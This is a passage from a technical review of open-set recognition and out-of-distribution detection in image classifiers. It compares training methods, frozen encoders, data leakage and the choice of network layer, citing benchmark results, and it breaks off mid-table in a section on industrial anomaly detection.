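| Objectosphere | 78.1% | 77.6% | 78.0% | 76.9% | 78.3% |
| K+1 | 77.8% | 78.7% | 78.5% | 79.7% | 79.6% |

ARPL was 0.3 to 0.5 points better than cross-entropy with every score tested, so an engineer training without outliers can choose the training method and the score separately. The two choices interact when training includes outliers, since PostMax improved K+1 by 1.9 points but made Objectosphere 1.2 points worse. The differences on P3 are small, and the ImageNet results have no measure of spread, but P2 shows a similar pattern with larger gaps. With GHOST, the area on P2 was 72.2% for K+1, 69.1% for cross-entropy and 67.6% for Outlier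 Exposure. A Swin-B transformer trained on P2 gave similar results.

### Magnitude collapse

The methods that did badly on P3, Outlier Exposure and Objectosphere, both make the features of outliers short. Objectosphere does this directly. With Outlier Exposure it is a side effect, because the easiest way to make all the probabilities equal is to bring h close to zero, which makes the logits nearly equal if b is small. When outliers resemble a known class, this leads to what van den Bergh and colleagues call magnitude collapse:

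1. Training pushes the features of outliers towards zero.
2. The network gives similar images similar features, so the features of the known class that resembles the outliers shrink as well.
3. Near zero there is little room between classes. Two perpendicular vectors of length 10 are 14 apart, but two of length 0.5 are only 0.7 apart. The shrunken class therefore overlaps with outliers, unknown classes and other shrunken classes.
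4. The system rejects or mislabels many images of that class, while other known classes may be unaffected.

A score computed from h can't separate images that coincide in h, though it could correct for shrinking alone by multiplying all the features by a constant. An earlier layer may still separate these images, but the study didn't test any.

The system accepted and correctly labelled images from some known classes more often than others. Differences in the classes' average feature length accounted for up to 38% of this variation on P3, but often less than 10% on P1, where outliers look unlike the known classes.

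A handwriting test shows the effect on single classes. The known classes were the ten digits, and the outliers were the letters a to m, some of which look like a 1. The table gives the share of 1s that the system accepted and labelled correctly, from the worst of the five scores to the best.

| Training | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 94.1% | 97.6% |
| ARPL | 86.7% | 96.9% |
| K+1 | 67.0% | 94.8% |
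| Outlier Exposure | 65.7% | 86.6% |
| Objectosphere | 58.1% | 88.7% |

### Why an extra output helps

With an extra output for outliers (K+1), training no longer favors short feature vectors for them, because the network has to give that output a probability close to 1. If the largest logit exceeds the next by g, its probability is at most 1/(1 + exp(−g)), so a probability of 90% requires g ≥ log 9 ≈ 2.2. Ignoring the bias b, g = δ‖h‖, where δ is the gap between the same two logits for a vector of length 1 in the same direction as the feature vector h. Training usually keeps the weights in W small, which keeps δ small. If δ = 0.5, h needs a length of at least 4.4 to reach 90%.

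van den Bergh and colleagues derive a length that is always sufficient for a probability above 1 − ε with C outputs:

‖h‖ > (log((1 − ε)/ε) + log(C − 1)) / δ

With 101 outputs, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.5, this gives 13.6. Outliers therefore get long feature vectors in a separate direction instead of clustering at zero. The scores are then computed only from h and the K known logits, without the extra output.

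However, K+1, like any training method, cannot separate a handwritten l from a 1 if they look identical, and with the least suitable score it lost a third of the 1s. Its lead on P2 also disappeared when the experimenters fixed a threshold on validation data. With GHOST, the operational open-set accuracy was 79.0% for K+1 and 80.0% for cross-entropy. With the MSP, it was 65.2% for K+1 and 76.4% for cross-entropy. Perhaps the thresholds suited outliers like those in training but were too lenient for new classes.

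### Why small benchmarks misled

The small CIFAR tests don't trigger magnitude collapse because they contain few outliers that resemble the known classes. The number of images is not the cause, since the handwriting test is also small and does trigger it.

Wang and colleagues had already found that Outlier Exposure worked very well on small benchmarks but poorly on large ones. On a dataset of bird species, it lowered the maximum logit's AUROC on the easier unknowns from 88.3% to 79.2% with outliers from Places, and to 75.2% with outliers from a large photo collection. They attribute its success on small benchmarks to overlap between the training outliers and the test unknowns. Choosing outliers that cover the possible unknowns is much harder for a large dataset. The K+1 results suggest that the training method also matters, because the same outliers did much less damage when the classifier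 had a separate output for them.

Small benchmarks can also give the wrong ranking of scores. Suppose a system may accept only 1% of unknown images. On the CIFAR test with 50 unknown classes, a network trained with cross-entropy accepted and correctly labeled 61.1% of known images using the maximum logit, compared with 11.6% using GHOST. On P2, GHOST did better, with 30.3% against 25.0% for the maximum logit.

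### Encoders trained on far more data

Instead of training a network on the K known classes, an engineer can use an encoder, a network that turns images into features, that has already been trained on a much broader collection. In *Open Horizons*, Bhatti, Karakay and colleagues (2025) compared three frozen encoders on CIFAR-10, with six known and four unknown classes. The encoders were a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a newer convolutional network called ConvNeXt-Tiny, and CLIP, a vision transformer trained to match images with their captions. They trained only a linear classifier on each encoder's features, using the six known classes. The table gives the AUROC.

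| Score | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-Tiny | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 60.1% | 65.7% | 84.5% |
| Energy | 64.6% | 70.6% | 87.5% |
| Mahalanobis | 48.1% | 49.1% | 87.7% |
| Nearest-neighbour | 52.6% | 50.9% | 88.0% |

CLIP was clearly the best of the three. With a threshold that rejected 95% of unknown images, the energy score kept 62.4% of known images with CLIP but only 15.3% with ResNet-50. But the small network that Vaze and colleagues trained on six CIFAR-10 classes reached 93.6% with the maximum logit, averaged over five choices of classes. Broad training therefore isn't necessary for good detection on this dataset, and frozen CLIP features did worse than a well-trained specialised classifier.

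The encoders differ in architecture, training data and training method, so the table can't show which of these made CLIP better. This was a class project, and its ResNet-50 results may be unusually poor. Bhatti and colleagues report giving that network 32 × 32 pixel images, whereas ImageNet training normally uses 224 × 224. The smaller size would shrink the final feature maps to a single position.

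Accuracy also doesn't reliably predict how well encoders like CLIP detect unknown classes. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, a linear classifier on frozen CLIP features followed the trend between accuracy and detection, but CLIP without further training and fully fine-tuned CLIP did not.

### Leakage

The four unknown classes in the CIFAR-10 experiment were frogs, horses, ships and trucks. ImageNet has labelled examples of all of them, and they are common subjects in captioned photographs. The linear classifier wasn't trained on these classes, but the encoders probably were. This is called leakage, and it means a high AUROC may not show that the system can detect something new. An operator who wants to reject frogs can reasonably use an encoder trained on frogs, but the result doesn't predict how well the system will reject a class that was missing from the encoder's training data.

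Leakage can't fully explain CLIP's lead, since the ResNet-50 had also learned from labelled frogs and trucks and still did badly, but it can distort comparisons. In the ImageNet experiments by Vaze and colleagues, a vision transformer departed from the general trend, and its earlier training had included some of the "unknown" classes. For their tests on birds, cars and aircraft, they avoided ImageNet pretraining because its classes overlap with those datasets. They started instead from a network trained without labels on scene images from Places. Van den Bergh and colleagues trained all their networks from scratch for the same reason.

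Leakage also occurs when the training data contains exact or near-exact copies of test images. According to *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025), OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, was 14.1 points more accurate on test images with near-identical copies in its training data than on the rest. Some of that gap could arise because widely copied images are easier to classify. The experiment also measured classification, not detection of unknown classes.

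Leakage can also lower a result, as in Balachandran's experiment with office memos, where the images used to fit the score included memos. But if an unknown class appears only in an encoder's earlier training, the encoder may have learned to separate it from the known classes, which makes it easier to detect.

Balachandran proposes a test for whether the data used to fit a score contain the supposed unknown class. It flags a benchmark if a linear classifier trained on known and unknown examples separates them almost perfectly but every ordinary score has an AUROC below 65%. The test caught 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and wrongly flagged one of 32 clean cases. It would probably miss leakage from pretraining, which tends to raise the ordinary scores' AUROC.

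### Shaping the features first

Bahavan, Seneviratne and Halgamuge (2025), in *SpHOR*, train the features for open-set use before fitting the classifier. Their method has two stages:

1. Give each class c a vector μ_c of length 1. Train the encoder, followed by a small extra network, so that each image's output vector v, also scaled to length 1, points towards the vector of its class. The loss is cross-entropy with probabilities proportional to exp(v · μ_c/τ), where τ is a constant. A further term pushes the class vectors towards being perpendicular.
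2. Discard the extra network and the class vectors, freeze the encoder, and train an ordinary linear classifier on its features.

The first stage uses Mixup and label smoothing. Mixup gives a blended image of a cat and a dog both labels, so training places it between the two class vectors. This is meant to keep ambiguous images, which stand in for unknown ones, away from the class centres.

The table compares SpHOR with ordinary training on ResNet-50s, using the maximum logit. Each cell gives the AUROC for easy and hard unknown classes.

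| Training | Pretraining | Birds | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with Mixup | none | 70.2% / 63.7% | 84.4% / 78.4% |
| SpHOR | none | 87.5% / 77.5% | 89.7% / 81.5% |
| Ordinary, with Mixup | ImageNet | 86.2% / 78.0% | 87.3% / 75.3% |
| SpHOR | ImageNet | 91.7% / 83.3% | 91.5% / 81.1% |
| Ordinary (Vaze and colleagues) | Places | 88.3% / 79.3% | 90.7% / 82.3% |

SpHOR beat ordinary training from the same starting point in every case. The comparison without pretraining is the cleanest because it rules out leakage from ImageNet. But on birds, SpHOR also raised accuracy on the known classes from 56.9% to 82.7%, so much of its gain may come from better features in general. Its advantage over the Places result is about four points on birds and disappears on the hard aircraft classes. Bahavan and colleagues could not obtain the network pretrained on Places, so their baselines were weaker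 than the published ones.

Mixup and label smoothing contributed much of SpHOR's performance. Removing them from the first stage lowered the average AUROC over birds, cars and aircraft from 93.0% to 86.9% on easy unknowns and from 83.2% to 79.4% on hard ones. Mixup therefore helped here, although it harmed detection in Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, where the unknowns came from other datasets. Pushing the class vectors towards being perpendicular had smaller and less consistent effects.

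SpHOR also made distance scores much more useful. Without pretraining, the nearest-neighbour score on bird features rose from close to chance after ordinary training with Mixup (52.5% on easy unknowns and 54.0% on hard ones) to 85.0% and 77.8% with SpHOR. A distance score can therefore fail at h because of the training method, which complicates any comparison of layers within a single network.

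## Does any single earlier layer detect unknown classes better?

An earlier layer sometimes detects unknown classes better, but researchers have not found one that does so reliably, even within a single network. Many of the gains they report depend on using images of unknown classes to choose the layer. The experiments also use different scores, and changing the score can matter as much as changing the layer.

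### Two comparisons from 2019

Mendes Júnior, Bondi and colleagues (2019), in *An In-Depth Study on Open-Set Camera Model Identification*, compared layers on an unusual task, identifying which camera model took a photograph. Their network had four convolutional layers and two linear ones, and was trained to recognise 18 camera models from patches of 64 × 64 pixels. They took features from three points: 128 values after the last convolution, 128 after the first linear layer (the pre-logit features h), and the 18 logits.

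They trained 12 kinds of open-set classifier on each set of features and tuned the settings in three ways. The unknown test photographs, many of them downloaded from Flickr, came from other camera models. Their main measure, normalised accuracy, is the average of the share of known photographs labelled correctly and the share of unknown photographs rejected. The table gives the best result for each layer.

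| Features | Normalised accuracy | Known, labelled correctly | Unknown, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last convolution | 77.8% | 68.8% | 86.8% |
| h | 82.7% | 86.4% | 79.0% |
| Logits | 81.9% | 85.8% | 78.0% |

The earliest of the three layers did worst overall, although it rejected the most unknown photographs. h's lead over the logits means little, because each row shows the best of 36 combinations, chosen using the test photographs. The best features also depended on the classifier. Logits were best for five of the 12 classifiers, h for three, the last convolution for two, and hand-designed features for the other two.

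Tuning made a bigger difference than the choice between h and the logits. The best classifier's settings were tuned by treating half of the known cameras as unknown. Without this step, the best result was 79.9%. A majority vote among six classifiers that also used only h and the logits reached 85.2%, but Mendes Júnior and colleagues picked that group from more than a million groups.

In the same year, Abdelzad, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Neural Networks Using an Early-Layer Output*, came to the opposite conclusion. Their detector is a one-class support vector machine (SVM), which draws a boundary around the training data without using the class labels. At a convolutional layer, they first average the absolute values in each map. They choose the layer as follows:

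1. Fit a one-class SVM to the training images' features at every layer.
2. Test each SVM on the classifier's own test images and on one set of unknown images.
3. Keep the layer with the lowest error.

For networks trained on CIFAR-10, this procedure selected the second convolutional layer of a VGG-16 and the thirteenth residual layer of a ResNet-44. Abdelzad and colleagues call these layers low-level. That fits the VGG-16 layer, but a ResNet-44 has 21 residual blocks, so the thirteenth is past the middle.

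On the ResNet, the SVM had an AUROC of 98.3% for TinyImageNet, compared with 87.7% for the MSP and 73.8% for a Mahalanobis score. That comparison changes both the score and the layer, whereas running the same SVM on every residual layer changes only the layer. The thirteenth layer had the lowest error for all four sets of unknown images: TinyImageNet, SVHN (house numbers), LSUN and iSUN (both scenes). The last residual layer yields h, so here an earlier layer beat h with the same score. Selecting the layer with any one of the four sets would also have identified the best layer for the other three.

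This is evidence for an earlier layer, but the result may not hold for other scores. A detector that treats all known classes as one group may not handle the gaps between the class clusters in h well. Mendes Júnior and colleagues explained the failure of one of their own classifiers this way. It began with a one-class SVM fitted to all known cameras and came second to last of the 12.

The unknown images may also have been too easy to detect. All four sets came from other datasets, and the experimenters shrank three of them to 32 × 32 pixels. Shrinking may leave traces that an early layer picks up whether or not the image shows a new kind of object. A test with CIFAR-100 images, which look much more like CIFAR-10 images, would have been harder.

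### An energy score at every layer

Guglielmo and Masana (2025), in *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, made the broadest comparison of this kind. They computed the energy score at every layer of a trained network, using that layer's activations in place of the logits. They then reported the result for the "best hidden layer", which an oracle selects from every layer except the logits. The oracle is a selection rule that uses information about which test images are unknown. The table compares the selected layer's AUROC with that of the ordinary energy score, which uses the logits. The ResNet is a ResNet-50 for ImageNet and a ResNet-18 otherwise, and EfficientNet-B7 is another convolutional network.

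| Network | Known classes | Near, logits | Near, hidden layer | Far, logits | Far, hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 87.6% | 90.3% | 91.2% | 96.0% |
| ResNet | CIFAR-100 | 80.9% | 71.6% | 79.8% | 86.1% |
| ResNet | ImageNet-200 | 82.5% | 86.7% | 90.9% | 76.1% |
| ResNet | ImageNet | 75.9% | 79.0% | 89.5% | 89.8% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | CIFAR-10 | 97.4% | 87.4% | 98.9% | 99.7% |
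| EfficientNet-B7 | CIFAR-100 | 87.5% | 84.2% | 86.9% | 99.8% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | ImageNet-200 | 75.0% | 78.8% | 86.5% | 93.0% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | ImageNet | 65.2% | 85.2% | 81.7% | 94.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 79.4% | 93.9% | 96.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | CIFAR-100 | 88.8% | 81.4% | 87.2% | 98.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-200 | 69.7% | 62.2% | 83.5% | 81.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 62.9% | 74.1% | 78.7% | 88.4% |

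The hidden layer did better in 10 of the 12 comparisons on far unknowns but in only 6 of the 12 on near ones. The largest gain was 20 points, for EfficientNet-B7 on ImageNet's near unknowns, where the logits had done badly. The largest loss was almost 15 points, for the ResNet-18 on ImageNet-200's far unknowns. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet-18's hidden layers did better on all six sets of unknown images, by 1.9 points (CIFAR-100) to 6.7 points (SVHN).

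A hidden layer is not necessarily an early one. Guglielmo and Masana observed that the best layers for detecting new classes tended to be near the end of the network. In EfficientNet-B7, the best layers included the average-pooling layers, one of which presumably produces h. They also compare hidden layers with the logits throughout, so a hidden layer outperforming the logits doesn't establish that any layer earlier than h is better than h.

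The results were more one-sided for corrupted images of known classes. Guglielmo and Masana tested networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 19 kinds of corruption, and the best hidden layer beat the logits on every one. Its average AUROC was 93.9%, against 78.1% for the logits. For fog the AUROC rose from 71.3% to 96.7%, and for changes in brightness from 56.5% to 83.0%. In open-set recognition, though, a layer that reacts strongly to fog may cause the system to reject foggy images of known classes.

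### Why the oracle flatters hidden layers

The oracle chooses a layer using its results on the unknown test images, which a deployed system doesn't have when it must choose. The test sets are large, so chance probably has little effect on which layer does best. It matters more that a layer may work well on one set of unknown images and fail on another, because the oracle can use a different layer for each set.

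In some of Guglielmo and Masana's best-performing layers, unknown images had higher familiarity scores than known ones. For these layers, they reversed the score and counted a high value as a sign of an unknown image, which turns an AUROC of 30% into 70%. No layer can fall below 50% under this rule, and a network has dozens of layers to choose from.

Suppose a layer has an AUROC of 30% on one set of unknown images and 75% on another. The oracle reverses the score for the first set only and credits the layer with 70% and 75%, an average of 72.5%. No fixed rule can achieve both figures:

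| Rule | First set | Second set | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| High score means known | 30% | 75% | 52.5% |
| High score means unknown | 70% | 25% | 47.5% |
| Oracle | 70% | 75% | 72.5% |

A second layer that reached 65% and 60% without any reversal would average 62.5% and be a better choice in practice. The oracle would still rank the first layer higher on both sets.

This happens in real networks. In *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Yu, Shin and colleagues (2022) measured how strongly images activate each block of networks trained on CIFAR-10. House numbers, which are visually plain, activated every block except the last less strongly than known images did. Shrunken LSUN scenes, which contain more fine detail, activated the shallow blocks more strongly than known images did. Strong activation in a shallow block would therefore suggest a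 known image when the unknowns are house numbers, but an unknown image when they are scenes. The energy score also rises with activation, so it probably reverses in the same way. Guglielmo and Masana's published tables don't show which winning layers had their scores reversed.

Because the oracle has these advantages, its losses are more informative than its wins. On near unknowns for CIFAR-100, it could use any hidden layer of the ResNet-18 and read the score in either direction, yet it reached only 71.6%, more than nine points below the logits. At least with an energy score, that network's hidden layers are clearly worse than its logits at detecting those images.

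### Doing without the oracle

Guglielmo and Masana then looked for a method that doesn't need the unknown images in advance. For each image, they combined the energies of all layers into one vector and measured how unusual it was compared with the training images' vectors. They tried three measures: the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean, the average distance to the nearest training vectors, and the error of an autoencoder, a small network that learns to compress and restore the vectors of known images. The AUROCs for the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 were as follows.

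| Method | Near unknowns | Far unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| Energy on the logits | 87.6% | 91.2% |
| Best hidden layer (oracle) | 90.3% | 96.0% |
| All energies, Mahalanobis | 66.5% | 87.6% |
| All energies, nearest neighbours | 85.1% | 89.0% |
| All energies, autoencoder | 81.8% | 86.2% |

All three measures did worse on average than the logits alone. The Mahalanobis version beat the logits on handwritten digits, house numbers and textures, but on photographs of places its AUROC was only 63.7%, compared with 89.3% for the logits. The energies evidently contain useful information about some unknown images, but none of the three measures gained from it without losing more elsewhere. Guglielmo and Masana conclude that selecting a layer remains an unsolved problem.

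They had more success when they added a term to the training loss that pushes the energies of known images away from those of ImageNet outliers at every hidden convolutional layer. On far unknowns, this reached an AUROC of 98.5% for CIFAR-10 and 94.1% for CIFAR-100, compared with 84.9% and 67.9% for the logits of networks trained without the term. Accuracy on the known classes fell by about four to five points.

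These gains were over weak baselines. The ordinary CIFAR-10 networks in this experiment were only 82.3% accurate, compared with 95.1% for those of Zhang and colleagues. Also, only one of the two methods had outliers to learn from. The benefit was less consistent on corrupted images, where the new training did worse than the ordinary logits for four of the 19 corruptions.

### A better layer or a better score?

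The energy score was a questionable choice for hidden layers, because Liu and colleagues designed it for logits. Training raises the logit of the correct class, so a high logit is evidence that an image belongs to a known class. Ordinary training doesn't make a large activation in a hidden layer evidence of the same thing.

The energy score also ignores which activations are large. Suppose known images always give the activations (5, 1) at some layer, and unknown images give (1, 5). Both have an energy score of log(exp(5) + exp(1)) ≈ 5.02, but the two vectors are 5.7 apart, so a nearest-neighbour score would separate them perfectly. The energy score may therefore understate how well hidden layers detect unknown classes, whereas the oracle overstates it.

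*MOOD* (2021) avoids part of this difficulty by training a separate classifier at each of several points in the network, so each point has real logits. The energies from different points were still not directly comparable and needed an adjustment.

Using a different score at the end of the network often helps as much as the oracle does. On the same CIFAR-10 classifiers, the nearest-neighbour score on h that Zhang and colleagues tested did slightly better than the best hidden layer on near unknowns (90.6% against 90.3%), but three points worse on far unknowns.

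A similar comparison is possible for ImageNet. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, 2026) tested standard scores on a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16 with the same sets of unknown images. The scores included ViM, which combines the logits with a residual computed from h. The last column below shows the paper's results averaged over the near and the far sets. Its energy scores on the logits are within about half a point of Guglielmo and Masana's, so the comparison should be fair.

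| Network and unknown images | Energy, logits | Energy, oracle's hidden layer | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, near | 75.9% | 79.0% | 72.0% |
| ResNet-50, far | 89.5% | 89.8% | 91.9% |
| ViT-B/16, near | 62.9% | 74.1% | 78.2% |
| ViT-B/16, far | 78.7% | 88.4% | 93.3% |

ViM beat the oracle in three of the four cases without seeing any unknown images or using any layer before h. On the ViT-B/16, most of the apparent advantage of hidden layers could simply reflect how badly the energy score works on that network's logits. The exception is the ResNet-50 on near unknowns, where none of the seven standard scores that Karmacharya and colleagues ran averaged more than 76.5%. An earlier layer may help there, if it can be identified in advance.

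### Why other studies favour the final layer

Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025), in *Mysteries of the Deep*, found that the final layer was usually the best single layer in the vision networks they tested, which included CLIP and several other transformers. This is compatible with Guglielmo and Masana's results because the two studies tested earlier layers differently. Meza De la Jara and colleagues scored each layer by the highest class probability. To get probabilities from an earlier layer, they applied the network's final classification or projection step to that layer's features without retraining that step. It had been trained only on final-layer features, so a poor result may mean that it didn't suit the earlier ones. They also always treated low confidence as the sign of an unknown class.

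A fixed final step can't be the whole explanation, though. *Catalyst* (2026) used simple activation statistics, which need no such step, and still found that the last residual stage separated known from unknown images best on every dataset tested. In the early layers, the two groups' statistics largely overlapped.

Results can differ with distance scores. *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* (2023) applied three such scores, including the Mahalanobis distance, to every layer of text classifiers. The last layer was rarely the best, but the best layer varied with both the score and the unknown texts, and an oracle was again needed to identify it.

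## Does the best layer depend on what kind of unknown appears?

The best layer does depend on the kind of unknown, but less neatly than a common account of neural networks suggests. In that account, early layers respond to edges, textures and noise, and late layers respond to whole objects, so early layers should be best at detecting images that look unusual, and late layers at detecting new classes.

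There is a plausible reason for the best layer to depend on the kind of unknown. Each activation in the first layer of a ResNet-18 depends on a patch of only 7 × 7 pixels. If a filter there subtracts neighbouring pixels, its output on a clear sky is close to 0, but when the camera adds noise with a standard deviation of 10 to each pixel, the output varies with a standard deviation of 10√2 ≈ 14. Later layers combine responses from larger areas, where random variations partly cancel, and training does nothing to preserve them. A fox's fur, by contrast, looks much like a dog's in any small patch, but its ears, snout and tail fit together differently. Only a layer whose activations cover several of these parts can capture this difference.

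In Guglielmo and Masana's CIFAR-10 experiments, hidden layers beat the logits on every corruption they tried, which fits the first half of this account. Other experiments fit it less well.

### Layer by layer on ImageNet

Karmacharya and colleagues measured AUROC at individual layers of a ViT-B/16 for four sets of images. At each layer they trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that encodes the activations as a long vector with only a few hundred active entries. They scored each image by the cosine similarity between its vector and the average vector of its predicted class.

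Textures and ImageNet-C, which contains known classes with added noise, blur and similar damage, were easiest to detect at earlier layers. NINCO, which contains new classes, was easiest to detect at the final layer. ImageNet-R contains drawings of known classes, so it should also have been easiest to detect at an early layer, but it was easiest at the final one. Perhaps drawings lack the details the network uses to recognise objects, so the late features change too.

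*From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (Gabetni, 2026) found a different pattern in the same kind of transformer. The experiment compared 10,000 ImageNet images with 10,000 shifted ones at each block. The middle blocks, roughly the third to the seventh, separated the two groups best. Gabetni argues that the early blocks do worse because different datasets share much the same edges and colours, and that the last blocks do worse because they are too specialised in the known classes to preserve other differences.

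However, the experiment used clustering measures instead of AUROC, and these may favour the middle blocks. One of them, the silhouette score, is (b − a)/max(a, b), where a is an image's average distance to its own group (known or unknown) and b is its average distance to the other group. If three tight known classes sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle, each at distance 1 from the centre, and all unknown images sit at the centre, a nearest-neighbour score separates known from unknown perfectly. But a known image is on average 1.15 from the other known images and only 1 from the unknown ones, so its silhouette score is negative. Late layers, which separate the known classes, can therefore score badly on this measure even when they are good for detection.

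The pattern also varies between networks. *Not All Layers Are Equal* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and Ranasinghe, 2026) used test labels to pick layers of CLIP for each image. For textures, this often selected early and middle layers of a ViT-B/16, but in a ViT-B/32 it selected mostly late ones.

### When every image is corrupted

Noise can affect all images, for example when a camera is failing. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this case by applying the same corruption to known and unknown images, using 15 types of corruption at high severity. A detector therefore had to find the new classes despite the damage.

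Scores fitted on clean training images failed badly on corrupted images. On ImageNet, the Mahalanobis score on h fell from 80.6% on clean images to 26.3% on corrupted ones, which means that corrupted images of known classes usually scored as less familiar than corrupted images of unknown classes. The maximum logit, which needs no fitting, fell only from 86.4% to 75.7%.

The method that Lee and colleagues propose, DART, uses no training images. At each layer it keeps two points, which estimate the average features of the known and of the unknown images in recent test data. An image's score at that layer is

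1 − d_known / (d_known + d_unknown)

where the two distances run from the image's features to those points. The fused version averages this score over several layers. DART makes its first guess about which test images are unknown from their softmax probabilities, and then updates both points with each new batch.

Lee and colleagues ran DART separately on each of the three blocks of a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-100, and on its final linear layer. With textures as the unknowns, Gaussian and impulse noise harmed detection most in the deeper layers, while motion blur and changes in brightness harmed it most in the earlier ones. One might expect noise to do more harm in the earlier layers, because their filters are sensitive to it. The pattern isn't settled. With LSUN scenes as the unknowns, the deepest block alone beat the fused score under Gaussian noise, even though the paper's plots for the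 same two datasets show known and unknown images overlapping more in deep layers under that noise.

Averaged over the 15 corruptions, fusion did better than any single layer and was more consistent. The standard deviation of its AUROC was 0.1661, compared with 0.2582 for the third block, the best single layer.

The second figure is surprisingly large. If every AUROC lay between 0.5 and 1, the standard deviation could reach about 0.26 only if the results split evenly between the two extremes. So the third block almost certainly fell below chance under some corruptions. With DART, this happens when the method guesses wrongly which images are unknown, which makes the two points swap roles. Swaps are common enough that Lee and colleagues added a correction for them, which raised the fused AUROC on corrupted textures from 75.0% to 80.6%. Some of the spread may therefore come from wrong guesses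 rather than a lack of information in the layer. Fusion would help in either case, since a swap in one layer affects only part of the average.

DART also performs worse when few of the images in a batch are unknown. In a test on clean ImageNet images, its AUROC was 96.5% when half of each batch was unknown, but 70.3% when only a tenth was.

### Pacemakers and coloured ink

Medical imaging provided early evidence that the best layer changes with the unknown. *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks* (Anthony and Kamnitsas, 2023) computed a Mahalanobis score after every operation in networks trained on chest X-rays. The first unknowns were scans with artificial marks pasted onto them. Grey squares were easiest to detect in the earlier layers of a ResNet-18, and a white ring was easiest to detect at a different depth. A weighted sum of layers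 tuned to detect one mark did worse on the other.

Two further experiments used real differences between scans. In one, networks learned to recognise fluid around the lungs from scans without medical devices, and the unknown images showed pacemakers. In the other, they learned from men's scans, and the unknown images were women's. The table compares the AUROC of the last hidden layer with that of the best layer, which an oracle chose using the unknown images.

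| Network | Unknown images | Last hidden layer | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | pacemakers | 57.1% | 75.1% |
| ResNet-18 | women | 55.6% | 72.2% |
| VGG16 | pacemakers | 55.8% | 76.4% |
| VGG16 | women | 55.2% | 76.3% |

These large gains are not evidence for using early layers. Anthony and Kamnitsas divided each network into four parts and added up the scores within each. On VGG16, the deepest part was best for both kinds of unknown. On the ResNet-18, the deepest part was best for pacemakers and the third part was best for women, but in the most refined version of the method the third part led by only 0.7 points (72.1% against 71.4%). For these unknowns, the useful layers were mostly a few steps before the end. A network that only has to separate two classes can discard almost all other information in its last steps, which may explain why the last hidden layer did so badly.

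Anthony and Kamnitsas suggest running a separate detector on each part and rejecting an image if any detector rejects it. With a ResNet-18 and both kinds of unknown, this gave a balanced accuracy of 71.4%, against 68.1% for the best weighted sum. However, they chose the four thresholds using the unknown images, so 71.4% is an upper bound.

In a follow-up, *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that how well a method detects ink on a photograph can depend on the ink's colour. They tested 40 detection methods, some of them on networks that classify skin lesions. The Mahalanobis score's AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink, which is similar in colour to the lesions, than for black ink. They ruled out other differences between the images as the cause by recolouring colour charts in the photographs.

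Their explanation is that changes in colour mostly move the features in directions where known images already vary widely. The Mahalanobis score gives these directions little weight, so it can overlook an obvious black mark. Methods that use hidden layers lost more performance on dissimilar colours than methods based on the network's output. An operator who knew that ink would appear, but not its colour, would have trouble predicting how well a given detector will work.

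These are mostly artefacts in images of known classes, so they provide little evidence about new classes. The survey *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) notes that Mahalanobis scores tend to do well when the context of an image changes but poorly when its meaning changes.

### Defects on a production line

Factories use similar methods to find scratches, cracks and missing parts. The best-known example is PatchCore, which Roth, Pemula and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection*. It works as follows:

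1. Run images of flawless products through a network trained on ImageNet.
2. At each position of the stage 2 and stage 3 maps, average the features over a small neighbourhood, and join the two stages into one vector per position.
3. Store a representative selection of these vectors.
4. For a new image, find each position's distance to its nearest stored vector. The largest distance, with a small adjustment, is the image's score.

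On MVTec AD, a collection of 15 kinds of products and materials, PatchCore reached an AUROC of 99.1%. Roth and colleagues chose the middle stages because the last stage has lost much of the detail about position and is specialised in ImageNet's classes, which have little to do with factory parts. They compared the first three stages but not stage 4. Stage 2 alone did well, and stages 2 and 3 together did best. With a larger network, adding stage 1 lowered the AUROC from 99.4% to 99.2%, although it helped to locate the defects. For surveillance video, which looks more like ImageNet, they switched to stages 3 and 4 but reported no results for other choices.

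Defects differ from new classes in ways that favour middle layers. A scratch doesn't change a bottle's class, and it may cover only a tiny part of the image. If it changed one feature by 10 at one of the 784 positions of a 28 × 28 map, PatchCore's largest distance would reflect the full change, but the map's average would move by only 0.013. Flawless bottles also look nearly identical, so an unfamiliar patch is strong evidence of a fault.

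A classifier of 1,000 varied classes has no such advantage. Its training images contain many kinds of fur, leaves, metal and sky, and most patches of a fox would closely match patches from dog images. PatchCore's success with middle layers is therefore weak evidence for using them to detect new classes.

### The same defects, two different best layers

*Analyzing Multi-Layer Visual Representations of Large Vision-Language Models for Anomaly Detection* (Hashimoto, Nishimura and Kurokawa, 2026) compares early and late layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the same product images. This model answers questions about pictures. It has a visual encoder, a language model, and a projector that converts the encoder's output for the language model.

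They tested two scores that need only flawless images. PatchCore keeps every position separate, while the other score averages the features over all positions and measures how well a small network can reconstruct that average. Besides MVTec AD, they used MVTec LOCO, which also includes logical faults such as a wrong number of parts. The table gives the AUROC for the visual side of the model.

| Features | MVTec AD, PatchCore | MVTec AD, reconstruction | LOCO, PatchCore | LOCO, reconstruction |
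|---|---|---|---|---|
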